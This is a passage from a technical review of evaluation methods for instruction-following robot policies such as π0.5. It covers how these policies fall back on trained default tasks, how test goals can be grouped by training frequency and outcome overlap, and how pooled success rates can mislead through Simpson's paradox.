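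For π0.5, the two average scores add up to 74.1%, so it finished neither task in at least 25.9% of episodes. Some of those episodes may be failed attempts at the commanded task. The gripper touched the commanded object in 30.8% of episodes, more than twice as often as π0.5 completed the commanded task, and touched the original task's object in 65.6%. A robot can touch both objects in one episode, so these contact scores can overlap. For π0 on CF-Long, they are 20.4% and 83.1%, which add up to more than 100%.

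A single episode can also satisfy both the commanded task and the trained one if the test accepts success at any step. In one real-robot test, π0.5 had learned to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, the model frequently went on to place the banana as well.

The Biased score also covers only one default. In another test, there were three identical cans of corn, one on the table, one on a plate and one in a bowl. π0.5 had 20 demonstrations of picking up the can on the table but only one for each of the others. When told to pick up the can in the bowl, it went for the one on the plate in five of ten trials and never for the one on the table. A score that counts only the original task would be zero here, although the robot went for the wrong can in half the trials. Recording whichever task the robot carried out catches such errors.

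#### Removing the original object

Fang and colleagues tested whether a robot that performs the old task when given a new instruction could have performed the new task. They removed the original task's object from the CF-Spatial scenes and gave the same new instructions.

| Model | Success with the object present | Success with it removed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| π0 | 34.4% | 51.1% |
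| π0.5 | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Average | 20.0% | 40.0% |

With the familiar object out of view, success doubled on average, and the share of episodes in which the gripper touched the commanded object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. The instructions and models were the same, so the robots were more capable of the new tasks than they had shown. π0.5 had succeeded less than half as often with the familiar object in view. OpenVLA-OFT still failed in 85.6% of episodes, so attraction to that object cannot explain most of its failures.

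Removing an object also leaves the arm with fewer things to bump into and fewer to choose from, which might raise success even for a robot that ignores instructions. An evaluator could check this by removing an unrelated object of similar size instead. If success hardly changes, the effect was specific to the original object.

### An average over two held-out tasks

The success rate for a group of rare goals is also an average, and one goal can account for most of it. Zhan and colleagues removed two tasks from the LIBERO-Goal training set, making sure that the objects involved still appeared in other tasks. They fine-tuned π0.5 on the remaining tasks for 6,000 steps, about a fifth of the full training, and then trained it briefly on demonstrations of the two missing tasks. Its average success on those two tasks was 27% after 10 steps of this added training, 31% after 100 and 91% after 1,000.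 The paper's text describes these step counts as numbers of demonstrations, but the results table labels them as training steps, which fits better with the 50 demonstrations that LIBERO provides for each task.

According to Zhan and colleagues, the averages after 100 and 1,000 steps came mainly from one of the two tasks, while the model consistently failed the other. They publish only the averages, but we can check this claim using the lower bound given earlier for a single group. If each task had half of the trials, the model could have averaged 31% after 100 steps by succeeding 62% of the time on one task and never on the other. To average 91% after 1,000 steps, it must have succeeded at least 82% of the time on the weaker task. The claim could therefore be true after 100 steps, but not after 1,000 unless the tasks had very unequal numbers of trials.

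The researchers also trained the model on many rewordings of each instruction and amplified the instruction's effect on its actions. They write that their method succeeded on both tasks. After 100 steps, the version with both changes had an average success rate of 31%, the same as the unmodified model. If the two models behaved as described at that point, only separate success rates for the two tasks could have shown the difference.

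### Are rare goals simply harder?

People may collect the most demonstrations of tasks that are easy to demonstrate, and those tasks may also be easy to learn. A robot could then do worse on rare goals because they are harder, even if it doesn't default to frequent ones. The ten-task experiments of Zhu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues can be used to check this, because both groups also trained the same model with 38 to 47 demonstrations of every task. The table gives average success rates calculated from their per-task results.

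| Study | Training data | Three frequent tasks | Seven rare tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Nearly equal | 73.7% | 42.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Imbalanced | 54.1% | 14.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Nearly equal | 69.2% | 51.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Imbalanced | 60.1% | 32.5% |

Much of the gap between groups comes from the tasks themselves, or from what the model had learned in pretraining. In the results of Zhu and colleagues, the gap was 39 points with imbalanced data, but it was already 31 points when every task had about the same amount of data. In the results of Chen and colleagues, it was 28 points with imbalanced data and 18 with nearly equal data. An evaluator who saw only the imbalanced results might attribute the whole gap to training frequency.

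Training a goal rarely still lowers its success rate. In the first study, the rare tasks lost about two thirds of their success when their data shrank, while the frequent ones lost about a quarter. This comparison does not isolate the effect of rarity, because the imbalanced set is also much smaller overall, with 154 demonstrations instead of 435. The most frequent task had the same 46 demonstrations in both sets, yet its success fell from 78.9% to 56.7% in one study and rose from 56.6% to 68.4% in the other. A goal's success therefore depends on the rest of the training data as well as on its own number of demonstrations.

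Reassigning how often each task is trained breaks the link between frequency and difficulty. Zhu and colleagues shuffled their tasks and drew new numbers of demonstrations, so the ketchup task went from 15 to 42 and the bowl-on-cabinet task went from eight to five. They used this set to check that their training method still helped, but the same design can test whether frequency affects success. If each task has a higher success rate when it is trained more often, difficulty does not explain the difference.

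Neither comparison shows what the robot does when it fails. To learn that, the evaluator needs to know which task the robot executed. Fang and colleagues report this for two of their real-robot scenes, each with 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration of each of two others. In the first scene, three identical cups stood in a row, and the frequent task was to pick up the middle one. When told to pick up the left cup, π0.5 picked up the middle one in eight of ten trials, with no failed grasps. It went for the left cup in the other two trials and succeeded once. In the second scene, the robot was told to pick up a can of Pringles. It went for the can in eight trials but succeeded in only two of them, and it went for the mustard in the other two trials.

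The two goals had one demonstration each, and their success rates are 10% and 20%, so a table sorted by frequency would put them side by side. But π0.5 failed with the left cup mostly because it pursued the frequent goal, and with the can mostly because it was clumsy. The cups are identical, and π0.5 picked up the middle one in nine of ten trials when told to, so the left cup's poor result is unlikely to reflect how hard a cup is to lift.

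### Changing the frequency in steps

The most direct test is to change only the training frequency and see whether behaviour changes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this for agents without commands by varying the share of distinguishing levels. Chen and colleagues did it for VLAs in their two-object scene, keeping the number of demonstrations for one object fixed and reducing the number for the other to give ratios of 1:1, 2:1, 5:1, 10:1 and 20:1.

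They gave the instruction for the rarer object and measured the probability that the policy assigned to a clear sideways movement in each direction. With P_F for movement towards the frequent object and P_R for movement towards the rare one, their score is

P_F / (P_F + P_R).

A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher score means the policy leans towards the frequent object even though the instruction names the other one. The score rose with the ratio. Hiding the parts of the image most relevant to the task pushed the policy further towards the frequent object.

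Fang and colleagues varied frequency over a smaller range on a real robot. They used 20 demonstrations of the frequent task in each scene and zero, one or two of each rare task, so each rare task made up at most 8.3% of its scene's demonstrations. Across four rare tasks with ten trials each, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the rare task, 8 with one and 22 with two. Success did not rise steadily on every task. Putting the cup on the plate succeeded in 3 of 10 trials with no demonstrations, 2 with one and 8 with two, while picking up the right-hand cup succeeded in 0, 3 and 2.

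Both experiments change two things at once, as Chen and colleagues point out about their own. Removing demonstrations of the rare task makes the frequent one more dominant and also gives the robot less practice at the rare one. An experimenter could separate these effects by keeping the rare task at, say, ten demonstrations and raising the frequent task from ten to 200. If the robot increasingly completed the frequent task when told to do the rare one, the cause would be competition between the goals rather than reduced practice.

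## Grouping test goals by similarity to training goals

Two goals that an agent never practised in a scene both have a training frequency of zero there, but an agent that falls back on its default may still pass the test for one and fail the other. An evaluator can separate such goals by how similar they are to the goals the agent did practise. Which goals count as close can depend on which of several similarity measures the evaluator uses.

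### Measures of similarity

When goals are positions, the simplest measure of similarity is the straight-line distance to the nearest training goal. The length of the shortest route also accounts for walls. In the maze experiments, both distances helped predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. But neither shows whether an agent heading for the training goal would satisfy the test goal on the way.

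Suppose the corridor is 20 m long in the hypothetical case of the delivery robot that always drives to the end. The desk in the side room is 1 m from the robot's usual stopping place in a straight line through a wall, but 8 m away by the shortest route it can drive.

| Test goal | Straight-line distance from the default | Route length from the default | Share of default runs that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
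| Door halfway along the corridor | 10 m | 10 m | 0.96 |
| Chair just beyond the stopping place | 0.4 m | 0.4 m | 0.84 |
| Desk in the side room | 1 m | 8 m | 0 |

The door is the least similar of the three goals to the default by either distance, yet the robot satisfies it by accident more often than the other two.

The last column gives the outcome overlap, which is how often behaviour aimed at a training goal h satisfies the test goal g:

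o(g, h) = P(Y(g) = 1 | the agent pursues h).

If h is the agent's default, this overlap is the accidental success rate a(g). An evaluator who does not know the default can compute the overlap for every goal trained in the scene and use the largest value. Unlike distance, overlap is not symmetric. A robot that completes "open the drawer and put the bowl inside" has also satisfied "open the drawer", but a robot that only opens the drawer has not satisfied the longer command.

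When goals are sentences or images, evaluators can compare their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or image, and similar inputs should get similar lists. The usual measure for two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|).

This takes little compute and needs no simulator, but the result depends on what the network learned to treat as similar, which is often the general topic or appearance. "Open the drawer" and "close the drawer" are opposite goals with the same topic and nearly the same words. Two goal images of a kitchen with the mug in different places may differ by only a few pixels, while two photographs of the same arrangement can differ everywhere because the light changed.

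Another option is to split each instruction into parts, such as the action, the object and the target location, and count how many parts differ from a training instruction. This count is easy to check, but it treats every part as equally important. *ManipScope* sorts its test scenes by hand into three levels, from a single replacement to combined constraints or actions that depend on each other. It warns that these levels are not a calibrated scale of difficulty.

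Outcome overlap also has limits. It is zero both for a spot just outside the tolerance and for one across the room, although the first may be much easier for the agent to learn. It does not account for unfamiliar wording. When Zhan and colleagues replaced object names with descriptions, the overlap with the trained behaviour stayed at its maximum, but π0.5 usually failed. Evaluators also need recordings of the agent to compute the overlap.

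### Close in words, incompatible in outcome

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO by modifying LIBERO tasks in five ways, two of which change the instruction. One rewords the instruction but keeps the task, for example by replacing "pick up the bottle" with "grab the bottle". The other changes the task, for example to "pick up the bowl". Both edits are small. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) averaged the LIBERO-PRO results over the four suites and found that π0.5 succeeded in 95.8% of episodes with reworded instructions and 0.75% with changed tasks.

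The high score on rewordings does not show that π0.5 understood them. Zhou and colleagues also gave a VLA strings of random letters, and it still carried out the scene's usual task.

Goal predicates explain how a small edit can matter so much. Let S_g be the set of states in which goal g holds. Goals g and h are incompatible if no state satisfies both:

S_g ∩ S_h = ∅.

The commands "put the bowl on the plate" and "put the bowl on the stove" differ by only one word, but a bowl cannot be on the stove and on a plate on the table at the same time. A robot that puts the bowl on the plate and stops has failed the second command. Two commands can therefore share most of their words and meaning but still be incompatible, because no single arrangement of objects can satisfy both.

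Achieving one goal can also achieve another that is worded differently. "Make sure the bowl isn't touching the table" shares few words with "put the bowl on the plate", but a robot that does the second has also done the first.

Two goals can be compatible even though achieving one does not achieve the other. A plate may have room for a bowl and a ramekin (a small baking dish), so one state can satisfy both "put the bowl on the plate" and "put the ramekin on the plate". But a robot that moves only the bowl will fail the second command every time. The same applies to combined goals. Zhou and colleagues describe a VLA that could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when one instruction asked for both. Each trained behaviour achieves only half of the combined goal, so neither passes a success test that requires both halves.

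A test goal can match a training goal exactly in a text comparison and still require a different motion. LIBERO-PRO also swaps object positions while keeping the instruction the same. According to *RHO* (2026), in the Object suite this moves the named object to a side slot and puts a randomly chosen distractor in its old place. A robot that repeats its trained motion will pick up the distractor.

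### LangGap: new instructions in the same scenes

Hou and Zhao group test goals by which part of the instruction changed. For scenes in three LIBERO suites, they listed the objects a robot could move, the places it could put them and the drawers it could open, and combined these into new tasks. They kept 59 new tasks after checking in the simulator that the robot could grasp the object and reach the place, and that the success test could detect the result. Each starts from the same state as an original task, so the robot can tell the two apart only by the instruction.

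The new tasks change the instruction in one of four ways:

- the object, such as a ramekin instead of a bowl;
- the target location, such as the stove instead of the plate;
- the spatial description, which says which of two identical bowls to move;
- the action, which becomes opening a drawer.

Hou and Zhao ran π0.5 for 20 episodes on each of the 59 new and 40 original tasks. Its pooled success rate of 50.7% (1,003 of 1,980 episodes) describes neither group well, because it succeeded in 93.8% of episodes on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

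The table divides the results for the new tasks by type of change and by suite. A dash means the suite has no tasks of that type.

| What changed | Spatial | Object | Goal | All three suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 3 of 160 (1.9%) | 166 of 440 (37.7%) | 54 of 160 (33.8%) | 223 of 760 (29.3%) |
| Target location | 0 of 240 | – | 0 of 20 | 0 of 260 |
| Spatial description | 11 of 100 (11.0%) | – | – | 11 of 100 (11.0%) |
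| Drawer action | 19 of 60 (31.7%) | – | – | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |
| All new tasks | 33 of 560 (5.9%) | 166 of 440 (37.7%) | 54 of 180 (30.0%) | 253 of 1,180 (21.4%) |

Hou and Zhao conclude that π0.5 neglects the target location more than any other part of the instruction. The last column shows 29.3% success for new objects and 0% for new locations, but most of that gap reflects which suites the tasks came from. Of the 13 location tasks, 12 come from the Spatial suite, where π0.5 succeeded in only three of 160 episodes with new objects and none of 240 with new locations. If three successes fell at random among those 400 episodes, all three would land in the object group about 6% of the time. The Goal suite gives some support to Hou and Zhao's conclusion, since π0.5 succeeded in 33.8% of episodes with new objects and failed all 20 with a new location, but those 20 episodes all test a single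 task.

Success rates also varied widely within each type, apart from the location changes. Success on individual object changes ranged from 0% to 80%. One of the five tasks with a new spatial description accounted for nine of the 11 successes. π0.5 opened the middle drawer in 65% of episodes, the top drawer in 30% and the bottom drawer in none.

### Did the successes match trained patterns?

Hou and Zhao suggest that π0.5 succeeds on a new object when the modified instruction happens to match patterns from its training. They do not define a match, and almost any command resembles something in training, so one can easily find a match for each success after the fact.

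A more specific version of this idea is that π0.5 can do a new task in a scene if it practised the same task in another scene. The drawer results fit this, since the Goal suite has tasks for opening the middle drawer and putting a bowl in the top one, but none that involves the bottom drawer. The object results may fit too. Every task in the Object suite is to put an item in a basket, so a command that is new in one scene could have been trained in another. In the Spatial suite, the original tasks only involve moving bowls, and π0.5 almost always failed when told to move a ramekin or a box of cookies.

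But the location changes do not fit this pattern. The Goal suite trains π0.5 to put a bowl on the stove and on top of the cabinet. In Spatial scenes, Hou and Zhao replaced the plate with the stove in four tasks and with the cabinet in four others, and π0.5 failed all 160 episodes. Perhaps a match also requires familiar wording throughout the sentence, or perhaps the habit of using the plate is especially strong in those scenes. Either could be right, but it is easy to add such conditions after seeing the results.

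An evaluator could test the idea properly in four steps:

1. Define a match before looking at the results, give each of the 59 tasks a score, and check whether the scores predict success within each suite. Comparing across suites could confuse matching with other differences between them.
2. Record which object the robot moved and where it put it. Hou and Zhao report only success, so a failed attempt to put the bowl on the stove could be a bowl on the plate or a bowl on the floor.
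3. Measure each new task's outcome overlap with the original task, to see whether any successes could be accidental.
4. Retrain the model without the task that supposedly provides the match. If success with the middle drawer in Spatial scenes depends on the drawer task from Goal, it should fall well below 65% when that task is missing, while success on unrelated tasks should not change much.

*ManipScope* includes a test much like the second step. For a scene with several candidate objects, it replays each starting state once per candidate, naming a different one in the instruction each time, and once with an empty instruction. It records the first candidate that the robot displaces by at least 5 cm. A robot passes on a starting state only if it picks the named object under every instruction, which a robot with a fixed favourite cannot do. Ten robot policies together passed on 3.9% of 1,000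 starting states. Choosing at random, regardless of the instructions, would pass on 16%. With two candidates, for example, independent random choices match both instructions a quarter of the time. The policies' lower pass rate suggests that they had fixed favourites.

The designers also checked other explanations for the policies' failures. An agent built on GPT-6 passed on 88% of the starting states, so the instructions were clear enough to follow. The policies failed in the same way on unmodified training tasks, so new scenes were not the cause. The designers left π0 out of their conclusions because it almost never completed the training tasks from which they derived the scenes, so its failures could reflect a lack of skill. Two policies trained on the same data did follow instructions about colour, so training data alone does not determine whether a policy follows its instructions.

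### Changed tasks in LIBERO-PRO

When Zhou and colleagues changed a task, they used only actions and objects that appear somewhere in the training set. OpenVLA and π0 still scored 0% on the changed tasks, and π0.5 scored 0.75%.

π0.5's average of 0.75% over Zhou and colleagues' four suites is much lower than the 21.4% it scored on LangGap's new tasks or the 13.2% on LIBERO-CF, although all three benchmarks give it new commands in familiar scenes. The gap is larger within single suites. An average of 0.75% means π0.5 cannot have exceeded 3% in any of the four, but Hou and Zhao measured 37.7% in Object and 30.0% in Goal. Zhou and colleagues supply new sets of objects for their changed tasks, while Hou and Zhao leave the scene as it was. The benchmarks also use different tasks, and the laboratories may have used different versions of the model. Evaluators therefore cannot treat "same scene,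 new task" as one degree of similarity and expect similar scores from different benchmarks.

Averages for other kinds of change can be just as hard to interpret. When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects in the Goal suite, π0.5 averaged 38% success. It succeeded in 88% to 98% of episodes on three tasks, including putting cream cheese in a bowl, and never succeeded on at least five others.

#### A model that reasons before it moves

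Tang and colleagues compared π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO with a model they trained very differently. They started from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that reads text and images and reasons in writing before it answers. They trained it to move a robot arm by trial and reward in the LIBERO simulator, without demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent. The π0.5 figures come from earlier work.

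| Change to the LIBERO tasks | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 74.4 |
| Instruction reworded | 95.8 | 73.3 |
| Objects restyled | 96.0 | 60.2 |
| Objects' positions swapped | 20.8 | 57.5 |
| Different task in the same scene | 0.75 | 57.4 |
| Average of the four changes | 53.3 | 62.1 |

The averages differ by only 8.8 points, although the gap on changed tasks is 57 points. π0.5 loses about one point when the objects look different and 96 points when the task is different. The reasoning model loses 14 and 17 points respectively, so changing the task hurts it only slightly more than changing the objects' appearance. We would expect this pattern if π0.5 had collapsed to the trained task and the reasoning model pursued the commanded one with moderate skill. Tang and colleagues write that π0.5 tends to carry out the scene's original task, though their comparison counts only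 successes.

The reasoning model's 57.4% is harder to interpret because its prompt gives it an advantage by explaining that an episode ends by itself once the task is done. If the model does the wrong task first, it can infer from the next camera image that it has not finished, and try something else. Some of its successes may therefore have begun with the wrong goal.

*RHO* tests a coding agent as a robot controller, without updating its weights on LIBERO. The agent succeeded on 61.6% of changed-task episodes in Spatial, 55.6% in Goal and 37.2% in Object. When objects swapped positions, its success rates in the same suites were 53.0%, 50.6% and 12.2%. The agent never learned to imitate LIBERO demonstrations, so a trained habit is unlikely to explain the 12.2%. The swapped Object scenes may be hard, so a low score there is weak evidence of collapse on its own.

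Tang and colleagues also tested two of OpenAI's frontier models, but only on the standard LIBERO tasks. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80.6% of episodes and GPT-6.1 Sol in 76.2%. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on a group of LIBERO benchmarks that includes LIBERO-PRO. Before that test, the model studied the available training data for each task and wrote notes and reusable code, which it could consult during every episode.

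This result shows that an agent can do nearly all of these tasks. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar goals, because preparing for a task makes it more familiar even if the model's weights stay the same. The same report finds that such preparation transfers poorly to tasks outside the demonstrations. An evaluator who groups goals by training exposure should therefore count what an agent studied before the test as well as what its developers trained it on.

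### Combining frequency and similarity

Evaluators can group goals by both training frequency and outcome overlap. The table shows this for two invented agents. The collapsed agent pursues every frequent goal it receives, a fifth of the rare ones and none of the held-out ones, which it never practised in the scene. Otherwise it pursues its default goal. When it pursues the commanded goal, it succeeds 95% of the time. The faithful agent always pursues the commanded goal and succeeds 80% of the time. The collapsed agent's success rate is S = f c + (1 − f) a, where f is the fraction of commanded goals it pursues, c is its 95% success rate on those goals, and a is the overlap with the default. Each cell gives the collapsed agent's success rate and then the faithful agent's, in per cent.

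| Training frequency in the scene | Default usually satisfies the goal (a = 0.9) | Default sometimes satisfies it (a = 0.5) | Default never satisfies it (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 95 / 80 | 95 / 80 | 95 / 80 |
| Rare | 91 / 80 | 59 / 80 | 19 / 80 |
| Held-out | 90 / 80 | 50 / 80 | 0 / 80 |

The two agents differ clearly only on the rare and held-out goals in the last column. The collapsed agent scores 19% and 0% there because it usually or always pursues something that conflicts with the command.

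When the default usually satisfies the goal, the collapsed agent scores higher than the faithful one, even on commands it never pursues. The scores in the middle column are ambiguous because an evaluator who sees 50% on held-out goals cannot tell whether the agent pursued its default and passed half the tests by accident, or pursued every command and failed half the time.

An agent that always pursued its default would score 0% in the last cell of the top row, so that cell can reveal goal-blindness, although the row cannot reveal collapse on unfamiliar goals.

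Grouping goals by only one of the two properties weakens the evidence. If every cell has the same number of episodes, the collapsed agent scores 47% on held-out goals when goals are grouped by frequency alone, and 38% on goals that the default never satisfies when they are grouped by overlap alone. Poor skill could explain either figure. It is a much less plausible explanation when the agent scores 0% on held-out goals that the default never satisfies but 95% on frequent goals in the same column, although the agent may still lack the skill for the new goals in particular.

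Published results for π0.5 cover only some of these cells. Its 98% on the standard Goal suite belongs mostly in the top right, because ten practised tasks share one scene. Its scores on the other three standard suites, and on reworded instructions and restyled objects, belong in the top left. Most of the new tasks in LangGap, LIBERO-CF and LIBERO-PRO probably belong in the bottom right, though none of these benchmarks reports outcome overlap.

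The bottom left cell, for new commands that the default satisfies, would also be worth filling because it can show whether an unfamiliar command disrupts the robot, though it cannot separate a collapsed agent from a faithful one. Suppose a robot has always put the bowl on the plate, and a user tells it to make sure the bowl isn't touching the table. A robot that has collapsed to its default will pass by putting the bowl on the plate as usual. If the robot instead hesitates or drops the bowl, its failures on other new commands may also come from disruption.

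## When pooling reverses a comparison between agents

An agent can do worse than another on every group of goals and still have the higher pooled success rate. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which an association between two variables emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into subpopulations (*Simpson's Paradox*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). For example, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Italy had a higher fatality rate among recorded cases than China, but China had the higher rate in every age group. In a comparison of agents, the two variables are the agent and whether its episode succeeded, and the subpopulations are groups of goals.

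In this invented example, two agents each ran 100 episodes.

| Test goals | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 72 of 90 (80%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Held-out | 1 of 10 (10%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| All | 73 of 100 (73%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Agent B's success rate is higher than agent A's by 10 percentage points on frequent goals and by 20 on held-out ones, but 13 points lower overall. This is because half of B's episodes had held-out goals, which are harder for both agents, compared with a tenth of A's. B would have scored higher if both agents had faced the same mix of goals: 60% to 45% with B's even mix, and 84% to 73% with A's mix of 90% frequent goals.

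We can split the 13-point gap into a part that comes from skill and a part that comes from the mix. With w for each agent's weights and s for its success rates:

S_A − S_B = Σ w_Ak (s_Ak − s_Bk) + Σ (w_Ak − w_Bk) s_Bk.

The first sum, −11 points, is the difference in the agents' skill on A's mix. The second, +24 points, is what B would gain by moving from its own mix to A's.

### Why a shared mix prevents a reversal

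Suppose both agents face the same mix, with weights w_k, and B has the higher success rate in every group. Then:

S_B − S_A = Σ w_k (s_Bk − s_Ak) > 0,

because every difference is positive, no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) gives the same argument for medical treatments, and calls a comparison fair only if both sides use identical weights.

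When agents are tested on different mixes of goals, pooling can reverse their ranking only if the weaker agent's success rate on its best group of goals exceeds the stronger agent's rate on its worst group. Here A's 80% on frequent goals exceeds B's 30% on held-out ones. If B had reached 85% on held-out goals, A could not have come out ahead whatever the mixes, because A's average cannexceed 80% and B's would have been at least 85%. The condition is easy to meet when the weaker agent has collapsed, since it does very well on frequent goals and even a better agent may struggle with unfamiliar ones.

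The proof concerns which agent is ahead. If the evaluator measures the size of the lead with an odds ratio, the pooled ratio can still differ from the ratio in every group. An agent's odds are its successes divided by its failures, and the odds ratio divides one agent's odds by the other's. If one agent succeeds on 50% of frequent goals and 10% of held-out ones, and another on 90% and 50%, the odds ratio is 9 in both groups. On an even mix of the two groups, the agents' overall success rates are 30% and 70%, and the odds ratio is about 5.4. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a shared mix keeps the overall difference in success rates within the range of the group differences, but doesn't do the same for odds ratios.

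### How agents come to face different mixes

Readers often compare scores from different papers, and Hou and Zhao's results show how this could mislead them. They retrained π0.5 on the 40 original LIBERO tasks plus 16 of the 59 new tasks in LangGap. The retrained model scored lower than the original π0.5 on both the original tasks (85.5% against 93.8%) and the new ones (20.4% against 21.4%). If one paper had tested the retrained model on only the original tasks, and another had tested π0.5 on all 99, a reader would see 85.5% against 50.7% and wrongly conclude that the retrained model was better.

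The mix can also shift by accident within one laboratory. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, compared two policies for folding a shirt, using the same five starting arrangements and five trials of each. Policy A succeeded in 72% of trials and policy B in 80%. Both always succeeded from three easy arrangements. From the two hard ones, A succeeded in three of ten trials and B in five of ten. If 80% of A's trials had used easy arrangements and 80% of B's had used hard ones, we would expect A to score 86% and B 60%. The same arithmetic applies when trials are grouped by goal instead of starting arrangement.

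Some agents choose their own practice goals, so no two of them practise the same mix. The agents that Akakzia, Serris and colleagues (2022) trained in *Help Me Explore* draw practice goals uniformly from the arrangements of blocks they have discovered so far, and an agent that has discovered more arrangements has a harder mix. Others favour goals of intermediate difficulty. Åström, Topp and Malec (2025), in *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning*, divide the possible goals into cells and weight each cell by

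1 / (|p − p*| + 0.01)²,

where p is the agent's success rate in the cell and p* is a target, such as 75%. A cell exactly on target gets 441 times the weight of a cell 20 points away. The agent also picks some goals at random, but much of its practice goes to goals that it reaches about 75% of the time. Its success rate in practice will therefore tend towards 75% whether it is skilled or not.

In Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent often slips sideways, even a perfect policy reaches some goals only about 75% of the time. Åström and colleagues found that their agent kept selecting these goals for practice after it had nothing left to learn about them.

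Evaluators can avoid the problem by testing every trained agent on the same goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, lists tests on externally defined goals among its evaluation methods. It also suggests that people could set goals for a trained agent interactively and adapt the evaluation to what the agent can do, but then each agent would again be tested on a different mix of goals.

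An agent's logged success rate can fall during training even as the agent improves. A curriculum starts with easy goals and adds harder ones as the agent learns, and an agent can create one for itself. According to *A Song of Ice and Fire* (2023), agents that favour goals of intermediate competence first target goals that serve as stepping stones to others. Suppose that 80% of an agent's early goals are easy, and that it reaches 70% of the easy goals and 10% of the hard ones. Later, 80% of its goals are hard, and it reaches 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. Its logged success rate falls from 58% to 50%, although it has improved on both easy and hard goals.

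Excluding episodes can also change the mix if the exclusions depend on what the agent did. Kress-Gazit and colleagues left out trials in which a robot never touched a bowl when they measured how smoothly its arm approached the bowl. That makes sense for a measure that stops at first contact, but the same rule could badly distort a success rate. Suppose a robot receives 50 frequent goals and 50 held-out ones. It reaches 40 of the frequent goals, stands still for 40 of the held-out ones and reaches two of the other ten, so its success rate is 42%. If the evaluator discards the 40 motionless episodes as malfunctions, the rate rises to 70%, and held-out goals fall from half of the test to a sixth. Mini and colleagues also discarded mazes, but their rule depended only on the maze's layout, so it would have removed the same mazes for any agent.

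Finally, developers may score agents on the commands users give them in deployment. People tend to stop asking for things a robot has failed to do, so a collapsed agent may receive fewer unfamiliar commands over time. Its success rate may then rise without any change in its behaviour.

Recommendation systems have a similar problem. Users can give feedback only on items the system shows them, and a popular system may show a few items very often. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, found that these few items can reverse comparisons that hold for most of the feedback. New systems that resemble the deployed one get inflated scores. When they grouped the feedback by how likely the deployed system was to show each item, the resulting rankings' correlation with rankings based on randomly shown items improved by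 14% on one dataset and 40% on another.

### Better on common goals, worse on rare ones

When two agents are tested on the same mix of goals, the one with the higher overall success rate must do better in at least one group of goals. It may still do worse on the unfamiliar goals, because a lead on frequent goals can outweigh that deficit.

Hou and Zhao trained another version of π0.5 on the 40 original tasks and five of the new tasks from the Spatial suite. They tested it on the same 99 tasks as the original model. The changes in the last column come from converting their percentages into numbers of episodes.

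| Tasks | Episodes | π0.5 | Retrained on 45 tasks | Change in successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 93.8% | 89.5% | −34 |
| New, Spatial | 560 | 5.9% | 10.2% | +24 |
| New, Object | 440 | 37.7% | 37.0% | −3 |
| New, Goal | 180 | 30.0% | 27.2% | −5 |
| All new | 1,180 | 21.4% | 22.8% | +16 |
| All 99 tasks | 1,980 | 50.7% | 49.7% | −18 |

The original π0.5 has the higher pooled score, but the retrained model does slightly better on the new instructions. It gains in only one of the three suites and loses a little in the other two. The original tasks make up 40% of the test, and the retrained model would have the higher pooled score if they made up less than about 24%.

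These differences are weak evidence that retraining helped. The net gain of 16 successes in 1,180 episodes could easily be chance, and so could the overall loss of 18. The loss of 34 successes on the original tasks, 24 of them in the Goal suite, is less likely to be chance. The new tasks in the test also include the five trained instructions, so the retrained model's score on new tasks partly measures instructions it had practised. Those instructions probably explain little of the gain, however. In a separate test the model succeeded on them in 4% of episodes, and that rate would account for about four of its 57 successes on new Spatial tasks.

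Two other models that Hou and Zhao tested show a clearer split. On the original tasks, π0-FAST, a relative of π0, succeeded in 47.5% of episodes, and SmolVLA, an open-source model, in 38.0%. On the new tasks, π0-FAST succeeded in 2.7% and SmolVLA in 6.4%. Over all 99 tasks, π0-FAST had a slightly higher success rate, about 20.8% to 19.2%, although SmolVLA carried out new instructions more than twice as often. The gaps on the original and new tasks are both too large to plausibly be due to chance. But both models failed in most episodes on the original tasks, so many of their failures on the new ones may reflect poor skill.

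#### The cost of adding the original tasks

Adding more of the original tasks to training seems to have hurt π0.5 on five new instructions. Hou and Zhao first trained it on just those five and one original task, and it succeeded on the five in 14 of 50 episodes (28%), up from 0 of 50 before retraining. When they trained it on the five and all 40 original tasks, it succeeded on the five in 2 of 50 (4%). They call this a dilution effect.

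This loss would barely change an average over the 45 training tasks. The five new instructions make up a ninth of the tasks, so falling from 28% to 4% on them lowers the average by 2.7 percentage points. A developer could offset that by raising success on the other 40 tasks by three points.

The drop may be due to the second model having far less practice at the new instructions, rather than to competition from habits learned on the original tasks. Both models trained for 200,000 steps. If each task contributed a similar number of demonstrations, the new instructions took up about 83% of the first model's training and 11% of the second's.

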